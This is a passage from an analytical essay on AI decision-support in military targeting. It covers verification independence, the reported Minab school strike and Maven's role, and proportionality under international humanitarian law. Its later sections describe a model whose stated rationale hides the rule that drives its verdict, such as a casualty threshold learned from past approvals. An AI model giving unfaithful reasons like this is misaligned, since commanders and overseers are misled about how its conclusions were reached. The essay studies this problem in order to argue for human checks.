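Two sources share a cause of error when a single fault would make both wrong. In the warehouse example, that fault could be the old target-list entry. If the army moved the rockets out after someone wrote the entry, every source that relies on it can wrongly report a rocket store.

Agreement alone does not show that two sources share a cause, because good sources agree whenever they are both right. The useful comparison concerns the tool's mistakes. Among ordinary warehouses that the tool has wrongly recommended, how often would the check also report a rocket store? If the answer is the same as for ordinary warehouses in general, the check is independent in the sense that matters here:

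*P*(check reports a store | civilian, recommended) = *P*(check reports a store | civilian)

The same must hold for real stores. If the check repeats the tool's mistakes more often than this, its result is weaker evidence than its own test record suggests.

A check by a different office or different software is not necessarily independent. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, staff compared the coordinates with databases that also had the embassy in the wrong place.

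### Five checks on the warehouse

The warehouse staff could check the recommendation in several ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

| Check | What it may share with the recommendation | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | The old entry, the rest of the file and the model's own habits | Almost nothing about the warehouse, though it shows whether the model answers consistently |
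| Ask a second model that uses the same database | The old entry and the rest of the file | A little, mostly when the second model disagrees |
| Read the cited intercept | The message, and the model's choice to cite it | Whether the rationale reports the message correctly |
| Order fresh imagery | Little, unless the enemy has staged the scene or the analyst expects a rocket store | Good evidence, if the building's use is visible from above |
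| Send an observer | Still less, with the same exceptions | The best evidence, if the observer can see the cargo |

Reading the intercept is a middle-ranked check because it tests a fact the model stated but not the model's conclusion. A linguist may find that the model mistranslated a word. If the translation is right but the message is ambiguous, the officer has learned only that the model quoted it accurately.

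The way the staff ask for fresh imagery can make it a less independent check. An analyst told to confirm a rocket store will tend to see one. If the staff ask what the building is used for and leave out the model's recommendation, the analyst is less likely to repeat the model's errors. An observer needs the same neutral instruction and may also be in danger, which limits how often a force can use one.

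Looking up the date of the old entry is hard to place in this ranking. It would show the staff which sources they can no longer count separately, but it adds no new evidence about the warehouse.

### What a check does to the odds

Suppose that the odds are 6 to 1 that the warehouse holds rockets, the figure reached after counting the recommendation but not the rationale. The staff order fresh imagery, which reports a store in 90% of real cases and 20% of false ones. A positive report has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and a negative one has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125:

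positive: 6 × 4.5 = 27, or a probability of 27/28 = 96%

negative: 6 × 0.125 = 0.75, or a probability of 0.75/1.75 = 43%

The practical effect is easier to see with 700 recommended warehouses, of which 600 hold rockets and 100 do not.

| | Hold rockets | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery reports a store | 540 | 20 | 560 |
| Imagery reports no store | 60 | 80 | 140 |

A force that attacked all 700 buildings would hit 100 civilian ones. If it attacked only those that the imagery confirmed, it would hit 20 civilian buildings and hold back 60 real stores for another look. After a negative report, a building is more likely civilian than military, so the commander can't treat the original recommendation as still valid.

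Now replace the imagery with a second model that reads the same database. Suppose that it agrees with 95% of the first model's correct recommendations. When a stale entry caused the first model's mistake, the second model repeats it. When something else caused the mistake, the second model repeats it 20% of the time. If *s* is the share of mistakes that come from stale entries, the likelihood ratio of its agreement is

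0.95 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.2)

With no stale entries, the ratio is 4.75 and agreement raises the probability from 86% to 97%. If stale entries cause half of the mistakes, the ratio falls to about 1.6 and agreement raises the probability only to 90%. If they cause nine in ten, the ratio is 1.03 and the probability stays at 86%. A commander who knew only the second model's general test record could not tell these three cases apart.

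The commander would learn more from disagreement than from agreement. In the nine-in-ten case, a second model that rejected the target would lower the probability to 79%. Running a second model makes sense as a low-effort way to flag possible errors, as long as nobody treats its agreement as verification.

If the tool tends to pick ordinary warehouses with guards and heavy lorries, an image analyst will also misidentify those buildings more than 20% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 50%, a positive report would raise the probability to only 92%. A second picture of the same roof would add little, because the same features could mislead the analyst again.

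### The school at Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented recent case of a shared error. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) states that a UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

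The reporting agrees that the target record was years out of date and did not show the walls between the school and the naval base. Erfan (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and had been online for years, according to the headline of The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

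An American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. The force therefore already had a correct independent check, but the later reviews apparently never used it.

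The age of the imagery does not fully explain the failure. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the walls went up and the playground appeared. If both reports are right, the school was visible in the old imagery too, and whoever used it either did not look closely or trusted the label. Semafor partly defends the reviewers, noting that they would have had little reason to doubt the label without comparing current pictures with older ones.

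It is still unclear what checks Central Command made just before the attack. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but no public account establishes whether anyone carried it out. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources as saying that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

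The role of AI is more disputed. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Some had expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Pentagon officials say Maven does not select targets independently, and Semafor's sources blame people rather than the software.

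These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Software that turns a database record into a list of proposed targets can recommend a school without making an error, and people can still be wrong to treat the school's presence on the list as confirmation. Erfan's headline goes further than the article, which describes outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-protection staff as causes alongside over-reliance on AI. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person made the final decision. Confirming this would not settle much, because that person may have relied on the same old record when approving the strike.

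Intent is also disputed. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says the UN mission concluded that the United States deliberately targeted the school building, and rejected the explanation that a stray weapon hit it during the attack on the base. Both that article and EconoTimes say the mission found reasonable grounds to believe a war crime had occurred, but they quote different crimes. An attacker can deliberately target a building while wrongly believing it is military, so the mission's finding does not establish that the planners knew children were inside. Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the adjacent compound, and considers this a sign that American forces failed to take feasible precautions. That conclusion does not depend on how much AI contributed.

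The Pentagon's findings might resolve some of this. According to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), officials planned to withhold them until after the 3 November midterm elections. The findings were still unpublished more than three weeks after the vote.

If the reporting is broadly right, the checks at Minab failed while several reviews relied on the same record. A language model reading that record would not have helped. A person with a web browser could have found the school through its website, which did not depend on anything in an American database.

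The database problem is much older than the AI. The system's central target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. American forces also made terrible mistakes without language models. Crootof (2026) compares Minab with a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

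### A rocket crew and a warehouse

An attacker must make only feasible checks, and feasibility depends heavily on what happens while the staff wait for an answer. Suppose a patrol is under rocket fire, and a drone overhead shows a crew reloading beside a barn. The next salvo is perhaps five minutes away. Fresh satellite imagery would take hours, and an observer would take longer. The commander can search the no-strike list, ask the patrol what it sees and have the drone circle the barn. If those checks raise no doubt, he can lawfully attack on less information than he would need the next day.

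A planned strike on the warehouse is different because the building will still be there tomorrow. It has also been on the target list for years, so the time available for verification includes those years as well as the time since the commander opened the file. A staff that failed to update the entry for a decade and then had one afternoon to prepare the strike cannot reasonably claim that it had only that afternoon to verify the target.

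The example of the 700 warehouses shows roughly when waiting is worthwhile. Checking them saves 80 civilian buildings, but some of the 600 real stores may supply a rocket launch during the wait. If a mistaken strike and a launch would kill the same number of people, and the 60 stores the imagery misses get a second look before they do any harm, waiting saves lives on average when the chance that a real store supplies a launch during the wait is below 80/600, or about 13%. The chance is probably far lower for rockets in storage on an ordinary day, but it is far higher for a crew that is already reloading.

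This is only an illustration, and no court applies such a formula, but it resembles Wolf's test of feasibility. It also shows why a warehouse can become an urgent target. If reliable intelligence indicates that a crew will collect the rockets within the hour, the commander's situation is much closer to that of the patrol under fire.

### A thousand targets a day

Speed makes every check harder. The Iran war opened with more than 1,000 targets in a day. According to techyes (2026), an official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the technology had let the United States go from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that language models could raise this to 5,000.

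Those figures measure how many targets a force can hit, and the number it can verify does not necessarily rise with them. If 100 analysts each work eight hours a day on verification, they can spend eight hours on each target at 100 targets a day, 48 minutes at 1,000, and less than ten minutes at 5,000.

The calculation is somewhat misleading for the opening day of a war, because a force can prepare most of those targets months ahead. Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation suggests that staff had much less time in the Iranian case. The order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February, and Maven cut work on the target lists from hours to minutes.

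In its June 2026 briefing for UN discussions, Human Rights Watch gave the clearest answer to the defence that there was no time for a check. It accepted that feasibility depends on circumstances, including operational constraints, but held that the concept is "not infinitely elastic", so self-imposed haste is no excuse. It gave the example of Project ASGARD, a British prototype presented as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

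A commander could reply that speed is often a military necessity and that people also die when strikes are delayed. If the first wave misses a missile launcher, its crew may move it and fire at a base or a city that night. Striking many sites at once can keep the enemy from organising a response, and Admiral Cooper said the aim of the AI tools was to make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". Since what is "feasible" depends partly on military considerations, the law does not require a force to fight slowly so that its analysts can keep up.

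That reply is convincing for launchers, air defences and other targets that can move or shoot back, but much weaker for a fixed building that poses no immediate threat. A force can attack the urgent targets at once and leave the others until someone has checked them, starting with the oldest records and the sites closest to civilians. There is also some reason to doubt how much the overall pace achieved against Iran. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who spoke to O'Connor, thinks that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, postponing a strike on a doubtful building would have sacrificed little military advantage.

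Human Rights Watch's argument about time should also apply to staffing. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one before the war, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. If a basic search of maps, websites and recent imagery took ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. Ten people could finish in a little over two eight-hour days, while one person would need about 21. A government that cuts the team and then finds the search impracticable has created the obstacle itself, as it would by setting an impossible deadline.

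Human Rights Watch also wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. A moratorium would go beyond what Article 57 requires, and it would not have corrected the database's record of the school, so a human planner using the same database could have proposed the same target.

### Whether better tools raise the standard

Software can speed up checks as well as strikes. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing proposed targets with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. If a machine can search for a school at every proposed site in a few seconds, a force attacking 1,000 targets can no longer say that it has too many to check.

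The American military has moved in this direction. After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

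Adding open-source information is probably the most valuable change because its errors have different causes from those in the existing file. A review that only rereads the file could repeat its mistakes. Maven also cannot correct outdated entries in the authoritative databases. If an analyst uses Maven to rule out a school as a target but nobody corrects the record, the next planner or model may flag the school again.

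The law requires more of a force that has these improvements, because a check that takes seconds is hard to call infeasible. The improvements are weaker evidence about what was feasible in February, when the software could not yet do this. But the ordinary version of the check already existed then, and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

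A force that buys better tools may use them mainly to attack more targets. Feldstein says current systems serve mainly to produce as many potential targets as possible. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths had often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers do not provide them. One modest reform would be to require an independent check in the contract for every targeting tool, and to measure how often that check catches errors in the tool's recommendations.

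### Congress and verification

Members of Congress have pressed the Pentagon on these points, mostly by asking for information. More than 120 Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the military was limiting civilian casualties in Iran and what role AI played in choosing targets. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked him for the status of the Minab investigation and a public release date by 26 October. The investigation had not been published by that deadline.

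Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) listed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

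None of these steps requires a commander to verify anything. Disclosure would still help, because outsiders cannot tell whether Central Command vetted the Minab site until the Pentagon publishes its findings. The witnesses' warning also applies to any future statute. A law requiring a person to approve every target would repeat what Pentagon policy already requires, and an officer could comply by approving a recommendation based on an outdated record. To prevent another Minab, Congress would have to require evidence from outside the database that produced the target, with an exception for emergencies and a record of who invoked it.

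## Proportionality judgements that rest on a machine's reasons

A commander may not attack even a confirmed military target if the strike would be disproportionate. Suppose fresh imagery shows soldiers carrying rockets into the warehouse, so the building is a lawful target. The model has also generated a paragraph on proportionality. According to that paragraph, few civilians will be present because the bombs will fall at 3 a.m., so the expected harm is not excessive.

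The model based the figure on a district-wide average, not on the hour. That average leaves out a caretaker and his family, six people in all, who live behind the loading bay.

### Factual and evaluative reliance

A commander relies on a model factually when he accepts its factual outputs, such as the number of people in a building, and evaluatively when he accepts its assessment that the harm would not be excessive. Although a second source can confirm the number of people, no sensor can measure whether harm is excessive. Two commanders might agree that a strike will kill six civilians and destroy 200 rockets, and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

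Such disagreement is common. According to Gisel, some experts at the Quebec meeting had received radically different answers to the same hypothetical case from different armed forces. One expert described an attack that would kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and thought there was no clear answer. Most of the experts accepted this and thought the law could work while leaving commanders a margin of appreciation, a range within which reasonable people may differ.

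The best argument for trusting a machine that nobody understands is its record, but that argument is weaker for proportionality judgements. A tool that reliably identifies rocket stores deserves some trust even if its rationales are unreliable, but testers can establish such a record only where the right answers are known. For excessive harm, they could only compare the model's verdicts with those of experienced officers. That comparison would be useful in clear cases, where nearly all officers agree, but in a close case it would show only which officers the model resembles. The commander then has little to rely on except the model's reasons, and Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations were much less informative for moral dilemmas than for medical diagnoses.

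*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) divides a proportionality decision into three assessments: the military advantage, the civilian damage, and whether the damage is excessive in relation to the advantage. A force could use a model for any of them.

### Estimating who is there

Suppose that 60 people still live in the warehouse district, which has 200 buildings. The average is 0.3 people per building, and "few" would be a fair description of that in a rationale. But the 60 people are ten families of six, each in its own building, and the other 190 buildings are empty. The average is accurate for the district as a whole, but any given building holds either six people or none. A commander who knew where the number came from could read it as a one-in-twenty chance of killing a whole family, and would have a reason to check whether the target building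 was occupied.

The stated reason gives the commander grounds to expect civilians. At 3 a.m. he can reasonably expect no office staff, but residents will be home in bed. The reason also fits poorly with the model's case for the target, which cited lorries arriving at night, because some of the people driving and unloading them may be civilians.

Israel's military has used a similar method in Gaza. As Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes it, the military divided the territory into 620 sectors and estimated from phone signals how many residents remained in each. Officers then assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as the rest of the neighbourhood. If half of a neighbourhood had gone, a building that once housed ten people would count as housing five. The method fails when the phone network is down, and it ignores that people in wartime crowd into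 some buildings and abandon others.

Statistical estimates can be more accurate than traditional intelligence. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured and damaged tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Traditional intelligence had put the figure at 1,400, and German records later showed it was 245. But the Allies were estimating a total, while a commander judging proportionality needs an estimate for a single building.

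+972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (2025) reports, citing two intelligence sources, that the army marked areas "green" when it calculated that no more than 20% of residents remained, and that it bombed houses there that were full of families. A strike on one school killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* likewise found that Israel's digital tools appeared to rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

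Just Security expects Israel to argue that nothing better was feasible early in the war, that a rough figure was better than none, and that Hamas's use of human shields limited the precautions it could take. The article accepts that this may be true of many strikes, but argues that a general practice of not looking was unlawful because Israel could observe any building in Gaza within minutes. That argument is convincing for planned attacks on houses, but less so for emergencies.

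By these accounts, people inside the Israeli military knew that the method was crude. An officer reading the warehouse rationale would not even know that the figure was based on an average. He can rely on an estimate if he knows the method and someone has compared its results with real counts. In an emergency, a district average may be the best information he can get. But he cannot rely on the figure just because the time of day seems a sensible reason for it.

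### Estimating the military advantage

The model's output may also include a rating of the strike's expected military advantage. Suppose the rating is high and the stated reason is that the rockets can reach a city, but the rating actually comes from the old target-list entry, written when the warehouse supplied a whole brigade. The new imagery confirmed that rockets are there, but not how many. One outdated record can therefore distort the proportionality judgement even after an independent check has confirmed that the building is military.

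The military advantage of attacking a target depends heavily on circumstances. One of Gisel's experts said that the advantage of killing an armed group's leader depends on the effect on its future operations, not on the leader's past actions. Killing two snipers brings less advantage if the soldiers they are firing at are in an armoured vehicle. The organisers asked the experts how a very effective missile-defence system would affect the advantage of attacking launch sites, and the same question arises for rockets in a warehouse.

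Heller, a defender of autonomous weapons, conceded in 2023 that assessing military advantage was harder to automate than estimating civilian damage. Models have improved much since then, and one with access to the campaign plan could probably write a competent assessment. The commander should still know better than the model what he needs the strike to achieve. He can use facts from the model, such as the rockets' range, once his staff have checked them, but he should not adopt its grade without knowing the basis for it. If he cannot explain what destroying these rockets would do for his operation, he has not anticipated the "concrete and direct" advantage that the rule requires.

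### Stating that the harm is not excessive

An unfaithful rationale for a verdict on excessiveness can hide a rule that the commander would never accept as law. Several armed forces set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs a higher commander's approval. Gisel's experts reported that in recent conflicts this number had fallen from double digits to single digits, and sometimes to zero. The limit determines who must approve a strike, and harm below it can still be excessive. Killing three civilians to destroy one broken launcher would be very hard to justify, even under a limit of ten.

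Suppose the model has learned from past approvals that strikes go ahead when the estimate is below the limit of ten. Its rationale discusses the rockets, the city and the hour, but its verdict depends only on that comparison. The commander wrongly thinks he is reading the legal reasoning behind the verdict.

Past approvals may also be a bad guide to the law. +972 Magazine has reported that Israeli policy allowed officers to kill up to 20 civilians in a house to hit one junior militant, and hundreds to hit a senior one. A model trained on approvals under such a policy would probably rate similar civilian death tolls as acceptable, while its rationales could still describe a careful balancing.

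A commander can use the machine's paragraph of reasons as a checklist of points to consider, but he should not substitute its verdict for his own. One of Gisel's experts warned that commanders may tick every box on a checklist without stepping back to assess the whole situation, although most of the others thought the benefits outweighed that risk.

A verdict that the harm would be excessive deserves more weight, even if the model's reasons are unfaithful. The 1987 Red Cross commentary says that the interests of the civilian population should prevail in cases that leave room for hesitation. A mistaken warning usually means only that the force has to take a second look, though in an emergency even that delay can lead to deaths.

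### Whether the law requires human reasoning

Some lawyers would object even if the model's conclusion were right. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations" and push aside the judgement, ethical deliberation and legal reasoning that the rule requires. Dorsey sees the casualty limits as an earlier example of this reduction to numbers. An algorithm could then appear to justify an unlawful attack.

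Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal scholar whose work Dorsey cites, explains more fully why the reasoning matters. Proportionality is a standard that requires someone to exercise discretion in the circumstances, unlike a rule such as a speed limit, which anyone can apply by reading a dial. Woodcock argues that whoever makes this judgement has to consider each case on its own terms, compare things that have no common unit, and recognise the value of human life. A machine-learning system instead matches the case to patterns in its training data, so Woodcock considers such systems unfit to recommend whether an attack is proportionate. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether machines comply "better" than people, because the law limits harm partly by requiring a certain quality of decision.

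Part of this argument is out of date. Woodcock was writing mainly about systems that output predictions, whereas a current language model can discuss the family, the rockets and the missile defences of a particular case in detail. But if the model's rationale is unfaithful, that discussion may not have influenced its verdict. The objection about patterns then still applies, and it is harder for a reader to notice that it does.

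On the opposing view, a commander who adopts a defensible conclusion complies with the rule however he reached it. Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, reviewed what states had said about autonomous weapons, found no consensus that the law requires a human decision to select and engage a target, and concluded that there is no such requirement. If a machine may lawfully make the whole decision, it seems odd to forbid a commander to adopt its sound advice.

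Heller adds that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and Heller sees no reason to think that they weigh harm against advantage better than machines do. Bo (2025) rejects framing the debate as a contest between humans and autonomous weapons. Heller's point is still a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human reasoning is good because it is human, but a weaker one to Woodcock, who accepts that human legal reasoning can be flawed but thinks the law requires people to do it.

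The Protocol's text partly supports each side. Article 51(5)(b) defines a disproportionate attack by the harm that "may be expected" and the advantage anticipated. If any competent commander with the available information would have judged the harm acceptable, the attack does not become disproportionate because this commander copied a machine's answer. Article 57, however, regulates conduct by requiring the people who plan or decide on attacks to refrain from disproportionate ones, which is difficult without considering whether an attack is disproportionate. A person who decides on an attack has this duty despite the lack of consensus about autonomous weapons.

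The opposing view therefore better explains when an attack is disproportionate, while Dorsey and Woodcock come closer to describing the commander's own duty. They go beyond the text if they mean that a commander may never use a machine's recommendation, since commanders also take legal advisers' opinions on the same question. Some of the disagreement reflects the difference Nasu describes between deciding on an attack and reviewing one.

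Even if the opposing view were right, it would not justify the warehouse commander's conclusion. A defensible conclusion has to rest on the information reasonably available, and he assumed that almost nobody lived there when a drone could have shown that a family did.

### Rebuilding the judgement from checked facts

An argument can be sound even if the model did not use it to reach its conclusion. If the premises are true, nothing important is missing, and the commander himself finds that they justify the strike, then he has made the judgement, and the faithfulness of the model's rationale no longer matters. He could not see what was inside the warehouse, but weighing harm against advantage is part of his job.

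To rebuild the judgement, the staff would ignore the model's figure and use footage and local records to work out who sleeps at the warehouse. They would estimate how many rockets are there and when the enemy could fire them. Then they would look for ways to reduce the harm, such as a smaller bomb or a different hour, and the commander would weigh whatever harm remained. Gisel's experts noted that American forces assess proportionality after taking precautions, while some European forces assess it early and then repeatedly. The experts all agreed that the last step must be a proportionality assessment.

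If crews will collect 200 rockets in the morning and fire them at a city, many commanders would probably accept the risk to six people. One expert in Quebec observed that when a strike prevents an unlawful attack on civilians, the commander is weighing civilian lives against civilian lives, although the law sets no ratio between them. But if there are only a few old rockets and the family goes to market every morning, a strike at 3 a.m. would be very hard to defend. The commander would also have failed to take a feasible precaution, because he could avoid the deaths by waiting a few hours.

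Rebuilding does not help if the staff work from the model's own list of reasons. They could confirm that the strike is at 3 a.m., agree that offices are empty then, and still miss the family. A low figure can also influence people who know it is unreliable, because they tend to stay close to the first number they see. The staff should therefore make their own estimate before seeing the model's.

The commander also has to make the judgement before the strike. A lawyer who assembles a good justification a month later may show that the attack was proportionate, but not that the commander took the care Article 57 required.

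### When a later discovery stops the attack

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies once it "becomes apparent" that the harm would be excessive. That wording raises a problem when the staff discover a fault in the model's reasoning but learn nothing new about the civilians.

Suppose that at 6 p.m. the commander approves a strike for 3 a.m. Two hours later an analyst reruns the model with a different strike time, gets the same civilian figure, and traces it to the district average. Nobody yet knows that a family lives at the warehouse, so it is not apparent that the harm would be excessive, and the defect alone probably does not trigger the duty to cancel. But the commander has lost the basis for his estimate, and his duty of constant care continues until the attack. He has seven hours to send a drone to check the warehouse. If he still has no answer at 3 a.m. and the rockets pose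 no immediate threat, he should suspend the strike.

If the drone shows the family at midnight, the commander has to weigh the harm again. He must cancel the attack if six deaths would be excessive. Otherwise he may still attack, but only after considering whether a different weapon or time would spare the family. More generally, the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia says that parties cannot rely exclusively on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground.

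The commander cannot escape the duty by leaving the drone feed unopened so that nothing becomes apparent to him. That would be a failure of constant care, and also evidence of recklessness if he already suspected what the feed would show.

Someone other than the commander may make the discovery. Gisel's experts said that a pilot who arrives to find more civilians than expected must reassess the attack, but that many pilots now release bombs at programmed coordinates and never see the target. In those cases, the analyst watching the feed needs a quick way to reach someone who can stop the strike. Heller notes that a cruise missile can take up to 15 minutes to reach its target, long enough for civilians to arrive. The attack can be cancelled only while someone can still divert or disable the weapon.

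A defect in the tool can affect many attacks at once. If the software team finds that the civilian figures for 300 planned strikes came from district averages, it should warn every headquarters using those figures. Commanders should then suspend each non-urgent strike until someone has looked at the building. They need not cancel all 300, since some of the buildings will be empty and some of the targets urgent.

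Past strikes can reveal the same defect. One of Gisel's experts said that commanders should change their expectations for later attacks when the effects of earlier ones repeatedly differ from the estimates. A force has to count the people it kills to see such a pattern, and Just Security reports that the Israeli military rarely tried to do so in Gaza, even when it reviewed its attacks.
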